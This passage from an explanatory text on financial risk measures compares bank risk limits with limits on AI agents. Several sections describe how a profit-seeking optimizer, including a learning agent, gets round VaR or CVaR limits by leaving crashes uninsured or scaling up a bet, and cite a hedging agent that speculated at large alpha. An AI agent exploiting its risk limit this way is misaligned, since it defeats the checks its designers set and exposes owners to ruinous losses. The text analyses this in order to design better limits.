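CVaR, unlike VaR, depends on the size of such a loss, but at the Committee's level of alpha = 0.025, a remote chance of ruin still adds little to it. A one-in-250,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 adds only about 160.

### When many banks obey the same limit

Banks respond to risk forecasts, and their responses move prices. Risk models omit this effect, as if markets were like the weather, which forecasts do not change. Daníelsson calls risk that arises from the market's own behavior endogenous.

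Suppose each of twenty banks holds $100 million of the same asset, the most that its VaR limit allows when daily volatility is 1 percent. A shock raises volatility to 2 percent, which doubles VaR, so every bank must sell $50 million. If one sale of that size lowers the price by 0.2 percent, twenty lower it by 4 percent. That drop raises the banks' volatility estimates again, so they must sell more. A CVaR limit would not prevent this, because CVaR also doubles when volatility does.

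The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1974 that statistical relationships break down when governments base policy on them. Daníelsson derives the corollary that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." In the example, the banks measured a volatility of 1 percent while they were trading for different reasons. Once the limit forces them all to sell, that figure no longer describes the market.

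Daníelsson's account of the 1987 stock market crash centers on portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling futures contracts as prices fall. The strategy had worked in calm markets, where there were always enough buyers. During the crash, the institutions using it all tried to make the same trades, and the futures market stopped working properly. Prices recovered soon afterwards, which Daníelsson attributes largely to the end of this automatic selling.

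By mid-1998, most financial institutions used similar risk models, fitted to about five years of low volatility, and often had similar limits. When Russia defaulted on its debt that August, the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40 and broke many of those limits. Institutions rushed to replace risky assets with safer ones, which drove the risky assets' prices down further and made buyers harder to find. In October the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001), in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, explain that many investors had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets, and that their automatic sell orders took effect at the same time.

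These episodes show that identical reactions can deepen a crash, but they don't show how much VaR rules contributed. Regulation played no direct role in 1987, and the fall of the dollar involved sell orders and hedges that traders would have used anyway. Daníelsson also accepts that most banks would reduce their risk after a shock even without a rule. The evidence against the rules comes mainly from simulated markets. In these simulations, bolder investors would normally buy when others have to sell, but a VaR limit stops them, so prices fall further and some markets collapse that would otherwise have survived.

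Daníelsson and colleagues sent their paper in May 2001 to the Basel Committee, which was planning to rely more heavily on banks' own models. They warned that the plans would make banks behave more alike in a crisis. They also expected capital requirements to fall in booms, encouraging banks to lend too much, and to rise in recessions, when the economy needs more lending. They urged the Committee to "reconsider before it is too late." They objected to basing regulation on VaR and similar methods, not to regulation itself.

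### What the crisis of 2008 added

In August 2007, as the crisis began, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." Under a normal distribution, the chance of one such loss is about 3 in 10^138. The distribution was very likely wrong, and a CVaR calculated from it would have been wrong too.

*Blame the Models* finds the worst failures in the ratings of securities built from US mortgages. The rating agencies often used data that did not include a recession. In good years, people default for personal reasons, mostly independently, but in a recession many default together. The estimated loss on one such product rose from an initial 2 percent to 27 percent. Poor incentives made the data worse, because brokers earned a fee for every mortgage and lost nothing if the borrower defaulted.

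Daníelsson does not think a different risk measure would have solved these problems, and calls it a mistake to believe that tail measures should replace VaR, mainly because they are hard to test against actual losses. The Committee did replace VaR but did not blame it alone, concluding that banks had also held too little capital and exploited differences between the rules for trading positions and for ordinary loans. The crisis is therefore good evidence against trusting models fitted to calm periods, but much weaker evidence for choosing CVaR over VaR.

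### Which lessons apply to learning agents

Calm training data is as dangerous for an agent as for a bank. The earlier robot that fails only in storms has an estimated CVaR of 0 if its training data contains no storms. The Committee's remedy works here too, since a designer can calculate CVaR under the worst conditions on record instead of average ones. The rule for risks with too little data is also worth copying. The earlier delivery robot could use an estimated distribution for battery failures and a prescribed stress scenario for children in its path.

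Agents that run copies of one policy resemble banks that all use the same model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes this comparison for AI agents built on the same underlying model, and shows that a fault in that model puts a lower bound on the fleet's tail risk, however many agents it has. Suppose each of 1,000 robots fails with probability 0.04, and each failure causes a loss of 100. If the failures are independent, the fleet's CVaR at alpha = 0.05 is about 5.3 per robot, close to the mean of 4. If all the robots fail together, CVaR per robot is 80. Even if a shared fault disables the whole fleet with probability only 0.01, CVaR per robot can't fall below 20. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their numbers are illustrative too, so the size of this effect in real fleets is unknown.

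The feedback seen in markets arises only when agents affect one another. Robots in separate warehouses can all have the same defect without one robot's caution endangering another. Delivery robots in one city do affect one another, as banks do. When a street floods, they may all choose the same detour and block it. A designer who trains each robot on a fixed record of traffic will miss this risk, so designers should test such agents together. Shutting them all down at once may not be safe. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, warns that financial systems may come to depend on AI so much that switching it off would cause more disruption.

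The comparison is closest for AI that trades in markets. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe, partly because the systems share data and react quickly. In a market, one bank's sale lowers the price of an asset, which immediately raises the measured risk of every other bank that holds it. Most robots have no equivalent of a market price linking them. For a single robot crossing rubble, the hazards are like the weather, largely unaffected by how the robot responds to them. Its data can still be misleading after it changes its policy, because the new policy may take it to places it seldom visited before. This problem is worse if the agent looks for gaps in its risk limit.

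Banks also hold capital, a safeguard that agents often lack. Capital can absorb losses that a model failed to predict, because the reserve and the loss are both money. Nagaraj and Lee point out that no reserve can retrieve leaked data or undo an irreversible action. They prove that no amount of spending on detection and recovery can satisfy a tail limit on irreversible harm, so the designer must prevent the action itself. The proof assumes that a reviewer cannot stop the action in time, which is not true if a person must approve each crossing before the robot sets out. In that case, human review can prevent the loss.

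## How an optimizer gets round a risk limit

An agent that pursues profit under a risk limit will choose the most profitable policy that meets the limit, even if that policy concentrates its losses in outcomes the limit does not count. Economists have worked out how traders can do this under VaR limits and, later, under CVaR limits.

### Insuring everything except the crash

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies an investor who must keep the probability of ending below a chosen level of wealth, the floor, at or below alpha, which amounts to a limit on VaR. The investor can buy insurance against any outcome and maximizes expected utility, the average of a score that rises with wealth, but more slowly as wealth grows. Insurance against a crash costs more, relative to the crash's probability, than insurance against a mild fall, because money is worth most when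 everyone is short of it.

Suppose an investor starts with 100 and uses the logarithm of wealth as the score. Under the VaR limit, the probability of ending below 90 can be at most 0.05. The table shows the investor's best plan with no limit, with the VaR limit, and with a limit on expected loss that Basak and Shapiro propose instead.

| | Normal | Slump | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
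| Price today of 1 paid in that outcome | 0.80 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Final wealth, no limit | 112.5 | 66.7 | 40 |
| Final wealth, VaR limit | 110.4 | 90 | 39.3 |
| Final wealth, limit on expected loss | 107.5 | 90 | 58 |

Without a limit, the investor ends below 90 in both the slump and the crash, which have a total probability of 0.10. To comply with the VaR limit, the investor must raise final wealth to 90 in one of them. This costs an extra 1.75 for the slump or 6.25 for the crash, so the investor insures the slump. Part of the money comes from the investor's wealth in the crash, so the loss in a crash is slightly larger than it would be without the limit.

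Basak and Shapiro prove that, whatever the investor's wealth and attitude to risk, the investor leaves the worst outcomes uninsured, up to a total probability of exactly alpha. In their calculations, losses in those outcomes were 1 to 10 percent larger than without a limit. The limit can also make the investor take more risk before the end of the investment period. When the market has fallen so far that the investor may end below the floor, the investor holds more stock than an unrestricted one would, hoping to recover.

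Their repair limits the expected loss below the floor, valued at insurance prices, instead of the probability of falling below it. In the example, a limit of 4 leaves the investor with 58 in the crash. In many of their realistic cases, losses in the worst outcomes were two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under the repair. Most of that gap comes from the repair reducing losses, since the VaR limit raised them by at most a tenth.

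A VaR limit can still be better than no limit. In a similar model, Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, found that VaR limits usually reduce market volatility and make severe losses less likely. Extreme losses became more likely only in some cases, typically when alpha was large.

### A bet that passes at any size

CVaR counts the size of the loss in a crash, so leaving the crash uninsured raises an investor's measured risk. But a trader can get round a CVaR limit by making a bet larger. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, consider a trader who shares in the profits but loses at most a job and a reputation, even if the bank fails. Such a trader can rationally risk an enormous loss.

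Suppose a bet costs 100 with probability 0.0005 and otherwise gains 2. The worst 5 percent of outcomes then consist of the loss, with probability 0.0005, and gains of 2, with probability 0.0495. The CVaR at alpha = 0.05 is

(0.0005 × 100 − 0.0495 × 2)/0.05 = −0.98.

The table shows what happens when the trader multiplies the stake. The trader's expected gain leaves out the loss, which falls on the bank.

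| Multiple | Possible loss | Trader's expected gain | CVaR, alpha = 0.05 | Entropic, theta = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | −0.98 | −1.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 10 | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20 | −9.8 | 247 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,999 | −980 | about 99,000 |

CVaR is positively homogeneous, meaning that it scales in proportion to the size of a bet. This bet has a negative CVaR, so every multiple of it does too, and all of them pass a limit of zero. The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous, and every multiple above about 5.3 fails the limit. The trader can still grow in safer ways. For example, a thousand bets that fail independently have a total entropic risk of about −1,900, well below the limit.

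A negative CVaR guarantees that the bet is favorable on average, because CVaR is never below the mean loss. VaR can be negative even when the bet is unfavorable. If the possible loss were 10,000, the bet would lose about 3 on average, but its VaR would still be −2. The objection to CVaR therefore applies only if large losses are disproportionately bad. They are at a multiple of a million, because the possible loss is then 100 million, which would ruin most owners.

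### When a limit has no effect

*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2020) defines a "rho-arbitrage" as a position that costs nothing to enter, has a risk of at most zero under the measure rho, and has some chance of a gain. It calls a risk limit ineffective if a trader who ignores losses can raise the expected gain without bound, whatever the budget. It proves that a limit on a coherent measure is ineffective exactly when the market contains a rho-arbitrage.

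To see why a rho-arbitrage defeats the limit, let Y be the cost of any position that passes it, and X the cost of a rho-arbitrage. For every multiple k,

rho(Y + kX) ≤ rho(Y) + k rho(X) ≤ rho(Y).

Because rho is subadditive and positively homogeneous, and rho(X) ≤ 0, the trader can add any amount of X without raising the measured risk. This holds for any limit, so tightening the limit does not help.

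The theorem assumes that the trader can buy unlimited quantities without moving prices, though buying and selling prices may differ. No real market fully meets this assumption. The theorem shows that the limit itself does not restrain the trader, who in practice stops only when prices move or money runs out.

Whether a rho-arbitrage exists depends on the market. If all returns are normally distributed, a position with mean gain m and standard deviation s has a CVaR of s × E − m, where E is the CVaR of a standard normal cost. A rho-arbitrage then requires a position, bought with borrowed money, with m/s of at least E. At alpha = 0.01, E is about 2.67, and Armstrong and Brigo consider a ratio that high unrealistic for investments of a year or less.

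In a complete market, where traders can buy or sell insurance against any event, the problem is much more common. Suppose a trader insures someone against a loss of 1 that has probability p, where p is at most alpha, and charges a premium of mp. Ignoring interest, the trader's CVaR is p/alpha − mp, which is zero or less if m is at least 1/alpha. At alpha = 0.05, the trader can sell unlimited insurance against any such event if the premium is at least 20 times the expected payout. Armstrong and Brigo prove that a complete market contains a rho-arbitrage for CVaR exactly when it offers insurance at such prices. In the Black–Scholes model, a standard model of option prices, the ratio of premium to expected payout generally has no upper bound, so a CVaR limit fails at every alpha.

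They also examined real prices for S&P 500 index options on five days in February 2014, looking for the smallest alpha at which a rho-arbitrage existed each day. This alpha was never above 0.0039 under a probability model fitted to past returns, and was below 0.0001 every day under one fitted to the option prices. A CVaR limit at the usual alpha of 0.05 or 0.025 would therefore have been ineffective on all five days under both models. The exact thresholds are uncertain, since two simulations of the first model gave 0.0019 and less than 0.0001 for the same day. The quoted prices also hold only for limited quantities.

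Herdegen and Khan independently reached a similar conclusion in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (2020). Their investor maximizes expected return and bears every loss, so the problem arises even without limited liability. They prove that no monetary, positively homogeneous risk measure can rule out ρ-arbitrage in every market unless it is as conservative as the worst-case measure. For normal returns and a ratio m/s of 2.5, they calculate that a CVaR limit fails once alpha exceeds about 0.016, so it fails at the 0.025 that bank supervisors chose.

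### Limits that tighten with size

Armstrong and Brigo recommend convex measures, which allow risk to grow faster than the bet, but convexity alone is not enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (2021) shows that agents can learn from convex measures by training trading agents on a convex variant of CVaR that subtracts a penalty based on relative entropy. Subtracting a penalty can only lower the measured risk, so every multiple of the earlier bet would also meet the risk limit under this measure.

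The measure must also be sensitive to large losses, as the entropic measure is and CVaR is not. Herdegen and Khan (2022), in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures*, show that a monetary measure needs this property to work in every market without true arbitrage. They propose replacing CVaR with Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall, which has the property and is no harder to compute. A designer can get part of the benefit by limiting CVaR at several levels. For example, a CVaR limit of 1,000 at alpha = 0.0005 would reject multiples of the bet above 10, because the worst 0.05 percent of outcomes contain only the loss.

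Armstrong and Brigo's other alternative is a limit on expected utility, set by a risk manager who considers large losses disproportionately bad. The manager's utility only has to fall slightly faster than in proportion to the loss. For example, suppose gains count for nothing, a loss of z counts as z^1.1, and the manager keeps the average of this quantity below 1. The limit then rules out taking more than about 10 times the bet. Armstrong and Brigo prove that, in a market with finitely many assets at fixed prices, such a limit is ineffective only if the market contains a true arbitrage, a chance of profit with no possibility of loss.

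The two alternatives can coincide. For example, keeping entropic risk below r is the same as keeping the average of exp(theta Z) below exp(theta r), which is a limit on expected exponential utility.

The usual objection is that giving up subadditivity encourages firms to split. Under the entropic limit, a trader could hold 5,000 times the original position by giving each of 1,000 subsidiaries 5 times that position. Each subsidiary would meet the limit, although all would lose together. Armstrong and Brigo think this argument has lost some of its force since the financial crisis, and that large institutions should face stricter limits than small ones. The argument is harder to dismiss for software agents, because they are much easier to copy than banks. A designer who uses a convex limit should therefore apply it to the combined cost of all copies.

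Capping the size of the bet directly is simpler. In *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020), the supervisor applies a VaR or CVaR limit to a trader's current position at every moment instead of only to the final result. If the trader can hold only cash and a stock, and the stock's expected return is not too high for its risk, the limit works because it amounts to a maximum holding. That maximum can still be too high. In one numerical example, once the risk limit exceeded about 130 percent of the starting capital, a risk-averse manager would have been better off if the trader had done nothing. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse also argue that a CVaR limit fails again if the trader can use options, because the trader can keep replacing one risky option with another that passes the check.

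### Putting the harm in the cost

If a limit on expected utility works, a designer might make expected utility the agent's whole objective. The agent would minimize E[v(Z)], where v measures how bad each total cost is. If losing 5,000 is fifty times as bad as losing 500, v(5,000) is fifty times v(500). The agent needs no separate aversion to risk, because v already gives large losses more than proportional weight.

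The main argument for expected utility is the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble not change which is better. CVaR violates it, so an agent that keeps recalculating static CVaR can accept a loss to reverse its own decisions. By the expected utility theorem, an agent with consistent, continuous preferences that satisfy the axiom acts as if it minimized the mean of some function v of the outcome. The designer can also set exactly how much weight rare disasters get, without a cutoff like alpha. Herdegen and colleagues show that, for many standard utility functions, an agent maximizing expected utility rejects any bet that might lose money once the bet is large enough.

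People do not always follow expected utility theory. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people are often cautious about gains but take risks to avoid losses. This is weak evidence against using expected utility for machines, because a designer has little reason to copy the human tendency to gamble when facing losses.

A stronger reply is that designers often get v wrong. Suppose the designer records the harm of losing the rescue robot as 500, but the true harm is 1,500. The true mean harm of crossing the rubble is then 15, more than that of the detour, but an agent that minimizes the recorded mean still crosses. An agent that minimizes CVaR at alpha = 0.05 takes the detour even with the wrong figure, because CVaR leaves a margin for understated harm.

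But CVaR also needs a cost for each outcome, and its margin is the same for broken wheels as for deaths. A designer who knows which harms are uncertain can raise the recorded costs of only those harms. CVaR is more useful when the designer does not know in advance which harm will be the worst, provided every serious harm has a roughly correct cost.

### Which agents resemble the trader

An AI agent is in the trader's position if its designer rewards it for one thing and limits its risk on another. The clearest case is an agent that trades for a company, earns reward for profit, and must keep the CVaR of its net losses below a threshold. It will search for positions like the bet in the example, and it can scale them far beyond what the designer intended.

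Limited liability can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and a disaster ends the episode with 50 steps left. The agent then loses 50 in reward, even if the owner loses a million. If the risk limit also lets earnings offset harm, the agent can use steady small gains to make up for the rare disaster.

Recording harm separately removes that offset. If only the loss is counted, the example bet has a CVaR of 1 per multiple, so a limit of 5 caps the multiple at 5. Basak and Shapiro's limit on expected loss has the same advantage, because wealth above the floor cannot make up for a shortfall. A limit on the CVaR of harm would still allow a 2.5-in-a-billion chance of losing 100 million. If such a loss would be unacceptable, or if nobody can estimate a probability that small, the designer should also cap the scale of what the agent can do.

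A robot that can cross the rubble only once per episode is much less like the trader, because it cannot multiply its stake. Unlike the trader, an agent whose whole objective is the risk measure has no conflict of interest. But if savings count as negative costs, such an agent may still benefit from scaling up a bet. In the example, an agent that minimized CVaR would choose the largest multiple available, because each additional unit lowers its CVaR by 0.98.

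François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, tested whether a learning agent does this. Their agent had sold an option and traded the underlying stock to offset losses on the option. CVaR was its only objective, and its borrowing was capped. They compared its positions with those of delta hedging, a standard method that tracks how the option's value changes with the stock price.

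| Alpha | Average extra profit over delta hedging | Correlation with delta hedging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.372 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.370 | −0.27 |
| 0.15 | −0.039 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | −0.369 | 0.97 |

At an alpha of 0.5 or more, the agent mostly stopped hedging and speculated instead, with high average profits and a small chance of very large losses. At an alpha of 0.15 or less, it followed the standard hedge closely and reduced the CVaR further, giving up some average profit. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) also found no sign of speculation at alpha = 0.05, with or without trading costs. A small alpha prevented speculation in these simulated markets, but it would not in a market that offered the example bet.
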